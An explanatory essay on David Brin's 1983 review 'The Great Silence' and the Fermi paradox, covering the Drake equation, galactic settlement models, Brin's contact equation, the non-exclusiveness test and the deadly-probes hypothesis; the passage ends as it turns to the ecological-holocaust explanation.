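# David Brin's "The Great Silence" (1983): a catalogue of explanations for the absence of aliens

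## The question Brin reviewed

David Brin's *The Great Silence* (1983) is a review article about why astronomers have found no trace of civilizations beyond Earth. Brin, a physicist and science-fiction novelist, published it in September 1983 in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society* (volume 24, pages 283 to 309), with the subtitle "the Controversy Concerning Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life". "Great Silence" was his name for the absence of any detected sign of extraterrestrial civilizations, whether signals, visitors, artefacts or large-scale engineering. Ted Chiang's 2015 short story and the astronomer Milan Ćirković's 2018 book are separate works with the same main title.

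By the early 1980s scientists had proposed many explanations for the silence, often to defend one of them. On his website, *DAVID BRIN looks at space exploration and seti*, Brin describes "The Great Silence" as a comparison of assumptions and theories that avoids arguing for a favourite. He also adapted it for the science-fiction magazine *Analog* as *Xenology*, a looser account of how the problem arose.

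### Counting civilizations that stay at home

The discussion of the 1960s ran on a formula by the radio astronomer Frank Drake. The Drake equation estimates N, the number of technological civilizations that exist in the Galaxy at one time, as a product of seven factors:

N = R × P × n(e) × f(l) × f(i) × f(c) × L

| Factor | Meaning | Value that Carl Sagan and others used |
|---|---|---|
| R | suitable stars formed per year, averaged over the Galaxy's history | about 1 |
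| P | fraction of those stars with planets in stable orbits | near 1 |
| n(e) | planets per system with the conditions for life | near 1 |
| f(l) | fraction of those planets on which life begins | 1 |
| f(i) | fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves | 0.1 |
| f(c) | fraction of intelligent species that build a technological civilization | 0.1 |
| L | average lifetime of such a civilization, in years | unknown |

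The first six factors multiply to a birth rate, and a birth rate times a lifespan gives the number alive at once. With the values in the table the Galaxy produces one new civilization a century, so N = 0.01 L. If civilizations last 10,000 years on average, about a hundred exist now. The estimates that Brin reports from the period were on the order of a million, which requires an average lifetime of a hundred million years. (An average can be that high even if most civilizations die young, provided that a few last for billions of years.)

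Researchers had evidence for some of these numbers. The Sun rotates slowly and has only about 0.5 percent of the Solar System's angular momentum, while the planets have the rest, so astronomers took slow rotation in similar stars as a hint that they also had planets. Chemists had made amino acids from methane, ammonia and other simple molecules, and radio astronomers had found organic compounds between the stars. For f(l), f(i) and f(c), though, Earth was the only inhabited planet anyone could examine. To generalize from Earth to the whole galaxy, researchers relied on the assumption of mediocrity, the principle that nothing about our place or time is special.

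The equation has no term for travel and counts civilizations where they arise. That seemed reasonable in the 1960s, because hardly anyone thought interstellar travel was practical. A million civilizations would be a few hundred light-years apart, too far to visit but within reach of radio. On this view the silence was not very puzzling, because radio astronomers had been searching for less than fifteen years, on borrowed telescope time, and had a million or more stars to search.

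### Settlement at a tenth of the speed of light

Before the Drake equation existed, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. He put the question to Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York at lunch at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950, and all three understood that he meant extraterrestrials. *Where Is Everybody?* (1985), by Eric Jones, collected letters from the three, who agreed on the question but differed on what followed. Teller thought not much had come of it. York remembered Fermi going on to estimate the probability of Earthlike planets, of life, of humans and of lasting technology, much the same factors as Drake's, and concluding that visitors should have come "long ago and many times over".

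Michael Hart gave the argument its full form in 1975 in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*. He began from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He reasoned that if others existed in the Galaxy, they would eventually have developed space travel and settled the Galaxy, including Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. Most of his paper is an attempt to rule out other explanations for their absence.

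One alternative is that the journey is too hard. Hart answered with a rough energy budget for a ship of mass M travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, c. Its kinetic energy is about 0.005 Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007 Fc², and Hart assumed that an engine could convert a third of that into kinetic energy. Equating the two gives F = 2.14 M, so a ship that only had to speed up would set out at 3.14 times its empty mass. Braking at the far end multiplies this by 3.14 again, bringing the total to 9.88 M, or about nine tonnes of fuel for every tonne of ship. The trip to Sirius would take 88 years. Hart thought that travellers might sleep through such voyages, live long enough that the duration would not bother them, or have descendants who would complete the trip.

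Hart also thought it unlikely that aliens had simply lacked the time to reach Earth. He imagined expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, all within twenty light-years, whose colonies would later send out expeditions of their own. Without pauses between voyages, the frontier would advance at the speed of the ships and cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that time. For settlers to still be on their way, the first spacefaring species would have to have appeared no more than about two million years before humanity, which Hart called a remarkable coincidence in a Galaxy about ten billion years old.

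Hart criticized explanations based on motive most strongly. A preference for contemplation over exploration might keep one planet's inhabitants at home in 600,000 BC, but their descendants could change their minds a thousand years later. The explanation also requires every other species in the Galaxy to share the preference. Brin later applied a similar requirement, which he called non-exclusiveness, to all the explanations. Hart concluded that humanity is probably the first civilization in the Galaxy and that a large radio search would probably waste time and money.

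That last step is optional. Ćirković's *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) reduces the reasoning to two premises: extraterrestrials are absent from the Solar System, and they have had ample time to reach it. It puts the time needed to settle the Galaxy at between one million and a hundred million years. Robert Gray's *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2015) recounts that David Viewing worked from much the same premises in 1975 but thought that extraterrestrials might well exist, and recommended looking for their probes as well as their signals.

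In 1980, Frank Tipler replaced the settlers in the argument with self-replicating probes. Each probe, about as intelligent as a human, would travel to another star and build copies of itself from local material. If each made two copies, 37 generations would yield more than a hundred billion probes, roughly one per star. The builders would pay only for the first few, so expansion is limited by travel time rather than expense. Tipler reckoned that such probes could explore or colonize the Galaxy in under 300 million years, even with the rockets of 1980. They also make it harder to explain the aliens' absence by a species losing interest, since the probes would carry on without it. Gray points out that this is a demanding task for a machine, which must follow its orders for hundreds of millions of years without deviating or evolving.

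### The case for a slow frontier

William Newman and Carl Sagan published the main reply to Hart in the journal *Icarus* in 1981. In an earlier version, in *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), they accused Hart of confusing a ship's speed with the speed at which a frontier advances, since new colonies need centuries or millennia to build up the resources for their own voyages. Their example was the Phoenicians, who founded Carthage. The Carthaginians settled ports in Spain, the Spanish reached America and the Americans launched space probes, but Lebanon, Tunisia and Spain had no spacecraft.

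Newman and Sagan took their model from population biology. Each settled planet fills up until it can support no more people, emigration rises with crowding, and only worlds at the edge have anywhere new to send people. This kind of spread resembles diffusion. Someone who steps left or right at random is typically only about ten steps from the start after a hundred steps. Newman and Sagan found that the frontier would advance several orders of magnitude more slowly than earlier authors had expected. Settlers from the nearest independent civilization could have reached Earth only if that civilization had lasted more than 30 million years. With zero population growth, the figure rose to 13 billion years, longer than the age Hart gave for the Galaxy.

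So nearly everything depends on population growth, which Newman and Sagan used to try to meet Hart's demand for a cause that applies to every society. A population growing at a fixed percentage grows exponentially, while the volume of space within reach grows at most as the cube of time. At 2 percent a year, the rate they assumed for humanity, even colonization at the speed of light would keep up for only about 500 years. Every society that survives must therefore learn to limit its population, whatever its biology or customs.

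The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that growth has to slow down, not that a society with a steady population will stop launching ships. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) makes the related objection that emigration to other stars could hardly relieve overcrowding, so there is little reason to treat crowding as the only motive for it. And if populations do grow, 30 million years is short compared with 10 billion. Brin thought the assumptions "extremely conservative" and the result barely enough to explain why nobody had arrived. He contrasted it with a calculation by Jones in which settlers fill the Galaxy within 60 million years.

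Later modelling has not resolved the question. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) notes that estimates of the settlement time vary widely with their assumptions. In the simulations in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, settlement readily fills the Galaxy even with slow ships and modest launch rates, which favours Hart. But the simulated settlements can also die out, and Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* describes a fairly wide range of cases in which the Solar System is among settled systems but has had no visitor for a million years.

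### Two camps

Brin found the field split. Those he called contact optimists, including Newman and Sagan, held that life and intelligence must be fairly common. They kept the high values in the Drake equation and looked for some reason why aliens had not contacted us. Defenders of the uniqueness hypothesis, including Hart, Tipler and Jones, held that we see no other civilizations because there are none, or almost none, and that one or more of f(l), f(i) and f(c) must be tiny.

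Brin was impatient with both sides. In the paper's conclusion, which Science Frontiers reprinted in *The 'great silence'* (1984), he describes some people hunting for "optimistic excuses" and others welcoming the silence as proof of an open frontier for humanity. Both approaches, he wrote, "suffer greatly from personal bias, and from lack of detailed comparative study". The dispute had become personal by then, and Sagan and Newman called Tipler's position solipsistic in a 1983 reply to him. It had also reached Congress, where Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler in 1981 when he cut off NASA's search for signals for the following year. To compare the explanations, Brin extended Drake's equation into a contact equation and sorted each explanation by the term it makes small.

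### What the silence includes, and what to call it

Brin's Great Silence covers much more than Hart's Fact A, which concerns visitors who stayed. In *Xenology* he notes that there is no radio traffic, no ancient alien city in the Earth's crust, no sign that anyone remade Mars or Venus, and no disturbance among the asteroids. He gives most weight to the fossil record. The Earth had only simple single-celled life for two billion years, and visitors who were merely careless with their rubbish could have changed everything that evolved afterwards.

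The wider definition makes an explanation harder to find. If interstellar travel is impossible, that explains Fact A but not the radio silence. The absence of settlers would still need explaining if everyone had given up radio. Other authors have used Brin's phrase more loosely. Hanson's *The Great Filter*, for example, applies it to the fact that extraterrestrials have not substantially colonized Earth.

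The more familiar name is the Fermi paradox, meaning the conflict between the silence and the arguments that civilizations should be common and should have had time to reach us. Gray objects to both words. Fermi never published on the subject, and none of his lunch companions remembered him doubting that extraterrestrials exist. Gray thinks he doubted that anyone could travel between the stars. The phrase "Fermi's paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, attached to Hart's argument, and Gray would rather credit Hart and Tipler. Jones called the problem "Hart's Paradox" in an undated Los Alamos note, and the title of *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) includes both names. Gray also denies that there is a paradox. The argument depends on the assumptions that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among their worlds and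 that they would stay for millions of years, and any of these may be false.

Gray's case about Fermi rests on a selective use of York's letter. He quotes York's memory that Fermi thought interstellar flight might be impossible, not worth the effort, or beyond the lifetime of a technological civilization. In the letter, which Jones printed, York then warned that he was hazy about exactly those remarks and that Jones should probably discount them. Gray leaves out the sentence before them, in which York recalls Fermi concluding that visitors should have come many times over. If York remembered correctly, Fermi did see a conflict between the estimates and the facts, though he need not have drawn Hart's conclusion from it.

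Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, replies that the history of a name has no bearing on the problem. Astronomers study planetary nebulae even though they have nothing to do with planets. He then takes up Brin's definition. For Ćirković, the puzzle is that we can detect no activity or trace of another civilization anywhere in our past light cone (the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now), although we should see many on conventional assumptions about what civilizations can do. Physical visits are then a special case, and the impossibility of starships is one candidate solution among several.

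This deals with the name and frees the problem from depending on starships, but it does less to strengthen the evidence. As Gray insists, an incomplete search cannot show that nobody is transmitting, and by 2015 the surveys that covered much of the sky had examined about 0.3 gigahertz of a radio window nine gigahertz wide. Ćirković has stronger evidence in the ages of planets and in surveys of other galaxies, which had found no civilization using energy on the scale of a whole galaxy. By one calculation that he cites, the median Earthlike planet in the Milky Way is about 6.4 billion years old, nearly two billion years older than the Earth. That head start is more than six times as long as Tipler's probes would need to fill the Galaxy, but it matters only if life on those planets produced beings who could use it.

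## Brin's contact equation and the explanations it sorts

Whether we would notice a civilization depends on how many systems it has settled and how visible it is in them, and Brin added both to Drake's count. An anonymous lecture summary of his paper defines the symbols but leaves out the formulas. Put together, the definitions give

C = Σ (1 + n_j) × A_j / N*

C is the probability of contact. The sum runs over every civilization that arose independently and exists now, so the number of terms is Drake's N. Civilization j occupies its home system plus n_j settled ones, and N* is the number of stars sampled. A_j is the contact cross-section, Brin's measure of how likely we are to notice that civilization. He borrowed the term from particle physics, where it measures how likely two particles are to interact.

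Suppose a galaxy has 10¹¹ stars and 1,000 civilizations, all easy to notice (A = 1). If each stays in its home system, they occupy one system in 10⁸, and a survey of a million stars will almost certainly find nothing. If one of them settles 10⁸ systems, the share rises to about one in 1,000, and the same survey should find about a thousand inhabited systems, nearly all settled by that one civilization. But if we could notice only one settled system in 100,000, the chance of detecting a civilization at any given star would fall back to about one in 10⁸.

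Another equation gives n_j in terms of the density of suitable stars, the radius the settlers have reached and how long a colony survives. Because the volume of a sphere grows as the cube of its radius, n_j rises steeply as the settlers spread. Eric Jones used figures of 0.0015 suitable sites per cubic parsec (a parsec is 3.26 light-years) and a frontier that advances 0.0005 parsecs a year. With those figures, a single civilization would hold about 21,000 systems after 300,000 years if its colonies lasted.

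Drake's N also counts only the civilizations that exist at one time. If the Galaxy produces one civilization a year, about the most the equation allows when R is 1, and each lasts 1,000 years, then 1,000 exist at any moment. But over ten billion years, about 10¹⁰ will have existed, and any of them could have started to settle other stars.

In a later essay, *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Brin wrote that nearly all of the hundred or so explanations fit under one factor or another of the equation. Defenders of uniqueness argue for low values of factors on the left, while contact optimists argue for low values of lifetime, speed or visibility on the right. Brin found it ironic that the optimists relied on death and failure.

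### Planets and the origin of life

In 1983 the evidence for planets around other stars was indirect. Astronomers had found more than 350 of these planets by the time of *Fermi's Paradox* in 2009. In Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), Brin put the fraction of stars with planets near one. This rules out any explanation that requires planetary systems to be rare.

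Planets suited to complex life might still be rare. Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee argued in *Rare Earth* (2000) that microbes are probably common but that animals need an unlikely combination of conditions, such as a large moon to steady the planet's axis and a giant planet to deflect comets. *Fermi's Paradox* cites simulations by Jonathan Horner and Barrie Jones in which giant planets often increase the number of impacts. We know of only one inhabited planet, so it is hard to tell which of its features life needed. Brin also points to moons such as Europa and Enceladus, which have oceans under ice. Such moons may greatly increase the number of places where life could exist, but creatures living under the ice might never learn that there is a sky.

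In the lecture summary, Brin concludes that nothing definite can be said about the origin of life, f(l). The main evidence for a high value was that life appeared within 700 to 900 million years of the Earth's formation, when the surface had barely had time to cool, which suggests a fast process. Later finds also suggest this, and *Fermi's Paradox* adds that microbes tolerate much harsher conditions than biologists once thought. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because if intelligence usually takes billions of years to follow, observers will exist only on planets where life began early.

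The main argument for a low value is that there is a large gap between organic chemicals and a cell that copies itself. In *Xenology*, Brin allows that the step might need some rare catalyst. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel had proposed in 1973 that another civilization deliberately seeded the Earth with microbes. An objection in the lecture summary is that complex cells did not appear until about 1.5 billion years after the first life, a long time for a visitor to wait before intervening again. Seeding also would not explain the silence, because it adds a civilization that should have left other traces.

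### Intelligence and technology

Brin argued against a tiny f(i) by pointing to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar designs. Dolphins, tuna and the extinct ichthyosaurs have much the same shape, and vertebrates and octopuses evolved similar eyes. Another civilization would not have to be human, so the relevant odds are those of evolving intelligence by any route, not those of evolving humans again (about 10¹⁸ to one against, by a rough count of mutations in the lecture summary). Chimpanzees and dolphins, whose ancestors separated long ago, had both learned to respond to sentences of four or five elements.

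One author had argued that intelligence needs a large genome and that genomes grow only when the whole set of chromosomes doubles. Because such doubling is so rare, the author put the chance of a mammalian genome at about 10⁻¹⁴. But doubling is almost always fatal to vertebrates, and genomes can grow gradually by other means. Salamanders also have larger genomes than people do. Brin concluded that f(i) was unlikely to be the factor that keeps contact rare.

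Brin later became less sure, and in a later essay he finds low values of f(i) more plausible than the other uniqueness proposals. Researchers had by then found tool use or rudiments of language in parrots, crows, sea lions and octopuses. This suggests more convergence, but all these animals seem to stop just below the level of dolphins and apes, as if under a glass ceiling. If there is a strong evolutionary reason for the ceiling, humans could be a very rare exception. Convergence among clever animals is therefore poor evidence about how often human-level intelligence evolves, since Earth offers only one case of it.

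That step overlaps with f(c), the move from intelligence to technology. Natural selection does not obviously favour the ability to build radio telescopes, since a species can dominate a planet with much simpler tools. According to the lecture summary, Brin mostly set this factor aside because nothing could be said about it with confidence and nobody claimed it was small enough to explain the silence.

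In his 2014 Cato Unbound essay, Brin suggests as an explanation for the silence that most species get stuck in feudalism. On Earth, he argues, most societies with farming and metals became hierarchies whose rulers protected their inherited position and held back science. Rulers elsewhere might never permit spaceflight or even a radio search. Brin ranks this among his ten best explanations, but it extrapolates from the politics of humans, who built radio telescopes despite that history. It also requires the stagnation to last for millions of years on every world.

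### How long civilizations last

Self-destruction was the explanation most associated with the optimists, particularly Carl Sagan. It allows for a Galaxy full of life in which technological civilizations are short-lived. Brin doubted that it was a sufficient explanation. According to the lecture summary, he thought it hard to support with anything firmer than a vague appeal to an aggressive instinct. A rare survivor could also keep the average lifetime of civilizations high. If 99 in every 100 destroy themselves within a century and the other survives for a hundred million years, the average is still about a million years.

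Sagan also used the idea to argue that the survivors would have outgrown aggression and would therefore have little wish to expand. Brin answers that rabbits are unaggressive but expand very well. He adds that natural selection would favour the few members of a species who did leave, because their descendants would settle the next world.

The means of self-destruction have multiplied since 1983. *Fermi's Paradox* lists biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and geoengineering alongside nuclear weapons. More dangers make any one civilization more likely to be short-lived, but the explanation must still account for any that survive. Resource exhaustion, another explanation in Brin's catalogue, has the same problem.

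Transcendence is the hypothesis that advanced civilizations abandon technology as we know it for something we would not recognize. The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky offered a version in 1933. In *Xenology*, Brin finds it hard to imagine that any species would give up the electromagnetic spectrum entirely, whatever else it discovered. Ćirković thinks the idea is too vague to tell whether it resolves the paradox. He also discusses a proposal from Karl Schroeder's novel *Permanence* (2002) that intelligence is an adaptation like any other and disappears once it no longer gives an advantage in its environment. Ćirković objects that extinct or simplified species should still have left large engineering works behind.

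### The speed of settlement

If civilizations do last, the next term to suppress is v, the speed at which a settled region grows. The 60-million-year figure that Brin quoted comes from Jones, who sets out the calculation in *Estimates of Expansion Timescales*, a chapter of *Extraterrestrials* (1995). Jones scattered possible sites through a simulated volume of space and let each colony's population grow until it could send out emigrants. The resulting speed is approximately

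v = 0.7 × αΛ / ln(2α/γ)

where α is the yearly rate of population growth, γ is the fraction of people who emigrate each year and Λ is the average distance between sites. Jones took 0.001 for α, roughly the human rate since the start of agriculture, 0.0001 for γ and 2.2 parsecs for Λ. The frontier then advances 0.0005 parsecs a year, or 0.0016 of the speed of light, and crosses a galaxy 30,000 parsecs wide in 60 million years. The lecture summary gives a speed of 0.016 of the speed of light as well as the 60 million years, but the two do not belong together. At that speed the crossing would take about six million years.

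The ships in Jones's simulation fly at a tenth of the speed of light, more than sixty times as fast as the frontier advances. They cover a hop of 2.2 parsecs in about 70 years, but a new colony needs about 3,000 years to grow before it sends out settlers in numbers, so faster ships would make little difference. A much lower emigration rate, γ, would also make little difference, because γ appears only inside a logarithm. Jones tried the value of 10⁻⁸ that he attributes to Newman and Sagan, ten thousand times lower than his own, and the Galaxy still filled in at most 300 million years. He thought their figure was a gross underestimate, because about three Europeans in ten thousand had left for North America each year in the eighteenth century.

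He also rejected their mathematics. A diffusion equation works when population density changes only slightly over the length of one step. At an interstellar frontier, a well-populated world may be next to an empty one. Jones compared this abrupt change to the shock front of an explosion.

This leaves population growth as the assumption that matters most. On Jones's figures, settlement takes about as long as the age of the Solar System only if α is below 0.0001 a year, and that would have to be true of every civilization. Each world in the model stops growing when it is full, but people must keep founding new worlds for millions of years at rates taken from human history. Jones warned readers to view such extrapolations with suspicion. He suspected that emigration would be very low, perhaps zero, if a place on a ship cost more than a few years of one person's labour.

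Some authors had proposed that settlers have not arrived yet because they need up to two billion years. According to the lecture summary, the rotation of the Galaxy would cut even this to about 500 million years. Others denied that interstellar flight is practical. Brin, who thinks the physicist Robert Forward refuted that view, points to light sails and antimatter as methods that need no new physics. Nobody has built such a ship, so the cost of the journey is still uncertain.

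Settlers might also have passed the Earth by. In *Xenology*, Brin imagines travel through black holes, which would concentrate civilization around the entrances and leave remote stars alone. If there were a usable black hole nearby, someone would have settled the Earth before humans could evolve, so we should not expect to see one. He also notes that life here is built from left-handed amino acids. If right-handed life prevailed everywhere else, visitors would find nothing to eat here. There is little chemical evidence for this second idea. Cyril Ponnamperuma and Rafael Navarro-González, in another chapter of *Extraterrestrials*, report equal amounts of both forms in laboratory syntheses and in meteorites, so these results give no reason for life elsewhere to be all of one kind. Neither idea explains the absence of settlers who lived in space habitats and mined asteroids.

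### Civilizations that we fail to notice

The remaining explanations make A small. Civilizations may exist, even nearby, without our knowing. The best-known version is the zoo hypothesis, which the radio astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973. In related proposals, the aliens are waiting for us to mature or have quarantined us as dangerous. Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris suggested that the aliens have a more self-interested motive, because a civilization that received the Galaxy's knowledge too early would have nothing original to contribute.

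In *Xenology*, Brin objects to the zoo hypothesis on the grounds that stars orbit the centre of the Galaxy at different rates, so the Sun's neighbours change. Conservationists may surround us now, but in ten million years the Sun could drift into the territory of a less scrupulous species. For the zoo to last, the whole Galaxy would need similar rules, but messages between its distant parts take tens of thousands of years. Brin also calls the hypothesis almost untestable. *Fermi's Paradox* similarly says that it makes no real predictions, because a sufficiently powerful zookeeper could hide anything.

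A simpler possibility is that astronomers are searching in the wrong way. A narrow beam between two distant stations would miss the Earth. Brin thinks a patient civilization would not waste energy on a beacon that shines in all directions for millions of years. It would use much less energy to send a brief signal to each promising planet in turn, perhaps once a year or once a millennium. Telescopes that examine small patches of sky for short periods would probably miss such a signal, so he proposes networks of smaller antennas that watch the whole sky. This explanation accounts for the radio silence but not for the absence of settlers, though it is one of the few in the catalogue that suggest an affordable test.

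Life in space habitats could account for both. Colonists who spend generations aboard ships may come to prefer them to planets. Brin thought such people might break up planets for building materials, which would reduce n(e) for everyone else. Or they might leave living worlds alone because they had no use for them, which would have the same effect as a deliberate zoo policy. Jones listed this possibility as a weakness of his own argument. With the anthropologist Ben Finney, he estimated in *Extraterrestrials* that people living on comets between the stars would spread through the Galaxy in about 300 million years. In that case, he conceded, the lack of obvious settlements in the Solar System would mean very little.

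Finally, civilizations may lose interest. Sagan and Newman proposed that people who no longer aged would avoid risks such as spaceflight, and others have suggested that civilizations might prefer virtual worlds to the real one. This lowers v as well as A. Brin replies that if 99 percent of civilizations stayed at home in virtual reality, the remaining one percent would soon dominate the Galaxy. His reply holds only if at least one of them can and does expand, which is more plausible if there have been millions of civilizations than if there have been ten.

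### Other ways to sort the explanations

Brin's scheme links each explanation to a quantity that someone might measure. Stephen Webb's 2002 book on the Fermi paradox instead groups fifty solutions by whether aliens are here, exist but have not communicated, or do not exist. Webb's grouping is easier to follow, but it separates explanations that depend on the same evidence.

In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković sorts the explanations by the assumption each one abandons. The zoo hypothesis is one of what he calls solipsist solutions, which abandon the assumption that our observations show the Galaxy as it is. *Rare Earth* abandons the assumption of mediocrity, which Ćirković calls Copernicanism. Catastrophic solutions abandon gradualism, the idea that the processes we see today also shaped the past. Ćirković considers gradualism the easiest of the three to give up, because geologists had already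 accepted that an asteroid impact ended the age of the dinosaurs.

His preferred example is hard to place in Brin's equation. Gamma-ray bursts, which are extremely energetic explosions, may have repeatedly sterilized much of the Galaxy and set evolution back on many planets at once. If the bursts have become rarer, many civilizations could be emerging at about the same time as ours. This explanation conflicts with the equation's assumption that the Galaxy is in a rough steady state, with civilizations appearing at much the same rate throughout its history. It does not require any factor in the equation to be small today.

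Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, drop that assumption and simulate each planet's history. A habitable planet passes from no life to primitive life, then to intelligent life and finally to a "Space Age" in which it can send and receive signals, with a chance of slipping back at each stage. We make contact only if a signal arrives during the roughly 65 years in which people have been able to detect one. A planet 200 light-years away, for example, must have been transmitting at some point between 265 and 200 years ago. If P_n is the chance that planet n meets its own deadline, the probability of at least one contact is

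p = 1 − (1 − P_1)(1 − P_2)(1 − P_3)...

with one bracket for every habitable planet within detection range. Spahn and Teufl varied the model's parameters at random. Even with habitable planets common, the median probability of contact was below 0.42, and it fell below 0.06 when life typically needed about 4.5 billion years to reach its Space Age, as it did on Earth. An explanation in this model is a region of parameter values where contact is improbable, so several moderately low values can do the work of one tiny factor.

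The result makes radio silence much less surprising. But the simulated civilizations never settle another system, so every n_j is zero. A signal also counts only if it arrives during those 65 years, whereas Hart's settlers could have arrived at any time in Earth's history.

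## The test of non-exclusiveness and the two explanations that passed

Several explanations in Brin's catalogue would account for the silence of one civilization but not of a million. Brin assumed that, in the words of the lecture summary, "diversity will prevail unless some mechanism exists to enforce conformity", and he called this assumption non-exclusiveness. An explanation that needs every civilization to behave the same way must therefore include a reason why they would.

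In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković calls the idea non-exclusivity and turns it into a rule of parsimony that favors explanations with the fewest independent local causes. Brin's version is a claim about civilizations that would be false if advanced societies converged on similar habits, whereas Ćirković's is a rule for choosing between hypotheses, which can follow it to different degrees. The two versions can give different answers. If every civilization eventually tried the same physics experiment, and it always destroyed the planet, the laws of physics would supply the mechanism that Brin asks for. But the explanation would still require a separate accident on every world, which would count against it under Ćirković's rule.

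### Self-destruction, zoos and uniqueness

Self-destruction does badly on either version, because politics on one planet does not affect politics on another. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that if only 99 percent of civilizations annihilated themselves, this would do little to resolve the paradox. If 1,000 civilizations each have an independent 99 percent chance of destroying themselves, the chance that none survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. For an even chance that all of them fail, each would need a failure rate of 99.93 percent. With only ten civilizations, a 99 percent rate would give a 90 percent chance of no survivors. The test is therefore hardest for contact optimists to meet, because they believe that civilizations are numerous.

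The zoo hypothesis seems to need the same uniformity. In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), Duncan Forgan notes that a single message or spacecraft would break the embargo, so civilizations that evolved separately would need someone to police it. Brin's test allows this kind of mechanism. Martin Barlow argues in *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) that we might lie in the zone of control of just one civilization, in which case the zoo depends on a single decision. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the zoo's keepers would need substantial resources to stop poachers from slipping in, while groups that made fuller use of their territory would gain an advantage over them. The zoo hypothesis can therefore pass the test only if whoever enforces the embargo has stayed in control for a very long time.

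It is less clear why the uniqueness hypothesis should fail. If chemistry makes the origin of life extremely improbable, it does so on every planet, and the explanation doesn't require civilizations to behave alike. Barlow writes that there are no objections to this answer "except that it is uninteresting". The lecture summary presents non-exclusiveness as an extension of the assumption of mediocrity, which would count against any hypothesis that makes the Earth an exception. But someone who rejects coincidental conformity could still accept that the Earth may be atypical, and would then have no reason to exclude uniqueness.

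### A Galaxy near equilibrium

Brin also assumed that the Galaxy is close to equilibrium, meaning that it looks much the same over long periods. Physicists often start with this assumption when they study an unfamiliar system, and treat changes as small disturbances. James Annis of Fermilab credits Brin with seeing how useful the assumption is here. In *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (1999), he notes that most answers to Fermi's question violate it.

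One of these answers is that settlers are still on their way. If they need 60 million years to fill a ten-billion-year-old Galaxy, we would have to be living in the 0.6 percent of its history when they are spreading. According to Annis, the view that humans are the first civilization and about to expand has the same weakness.

One reply is that in a full Galaxy, someone would probably have settled the Earth before humans could evolve, so a species like ours can only find itself in the earlier stage, however short it is. Annis regards this kind of reasoning as a "just so" story. It makes our position unsurprising but doesn't explain why the Galaxy took so long to fill.

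### Deadly probes

The deadly-probes hypothesis needs only one unusual civilization. If one in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic, the rate assumed in the lecture summary, the chance of at least one hostile builder is 63 percent among 10,000 civilizations and above 99.99 percent among 100,000. Diversity among civilizations therefore makes this hypothesis more likely, even though it undermines self-destruction as an explanation.

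The builder sends out self-replicating probes, which multiply until they have spread through the Galaxy. In *Xenology*, Brin credits the idea of deliberately destructive probes to the novelist Gregory Benford, whose imagined builders want no competitors. Brin's example of a weapon released by accident is the novelist Fred Saberhagen's "Berserkers". A harmless explorer could also become dangerous through an inherited copying error. Whatever their origin, the probes wait for new radio traffic, home in on the source and destroy it. Each young civilization dies soon after it discovers radio, so L is short everywhere, while every other factor in the contact equation can keep its optimistic value. Any civilization that learned of the danger would stop leaking radio waves, which would deepen the silence.

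Our own survival limits how common such probes can be. Suppose a probe travels at a tenth of the speed of light and sets out as soon as it detects a signal. If it is d light-years away, the signal takes d years to reach it and the probe takes 10d years to reach us, so it attacks 11d years after the broadcast. We have been broadcasting for roughly a century without being attacked, so no such probe was waiting within about nine light-years. Tipler's figure of one probe per star is therefore too high, unless the probes delay their attack.

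They cannot be too sparse either, because they must strike before their target can scatter to other stars. Brin thought humans might launch starships within a few centuries. If the probes have 300 years, there must be one within about 27 light-years of every new civilization. (For probes that travel at nearly the speed of light, the corresponding limits are about 50 and 150 light-years.)

Hanson raises a different difficulty in *The Great Filter*, asking why the probes would not also colonize the systems they visit if colonization takes little effort. Colonizing would produce more probes and deny resources to competitors, and it would also make the probes visible. A builder might have programmed them to stay inconspicuous, but over millions of generations a faulty strain that colonized would outnumber those that still followed the program.

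*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) applies the standard predator-prey equations to a mutant strain of probes that uses other probes as raw material. In this model, the predators do not reduce their prey enough to resolve the paradox. The model does not directly cover attacks on civilizations.

Hanson was less dismissive in a mailing-list message titled *low profile*, sent in October 1996, when an earlier version of his essay was already in circulation. He wrote that the berserker idea was "well worth more attention than I gave it". He suggested that a newly detectable civilization might flee, and that its refugees would have to change course on the way and disguise any signal home as cosmic background noise. Those who stayed would need strict policing, because one careless transmission could expose everyone.

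Attacking is also risky. A signal might be bait, and a probe sent to destroy its source might lead an enemy back to the attacker's home. Each hostile power would also prefer that another took the risk. Hanson guessed that the best strategy for everyone was to expand as aggressively as possible, since a system could turn itself into a billion or more probes within a few years, before any attacker arrived. He thought a simulation should check this. If he is right, a Galaxy with berserkers in it would be full of visible expansion. But only a civilization that can already build interstellar probes could use this strategy, and under the deadly-probes hypothesis the victims die before they reach that point.

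### Ecological holocaust

The other explanation that passed Brin's test begins with ordinary settlers. Most studies of galactic settlement focus on the frontier, but in *Xenology* Brin asks what happens to the worlds behind it.

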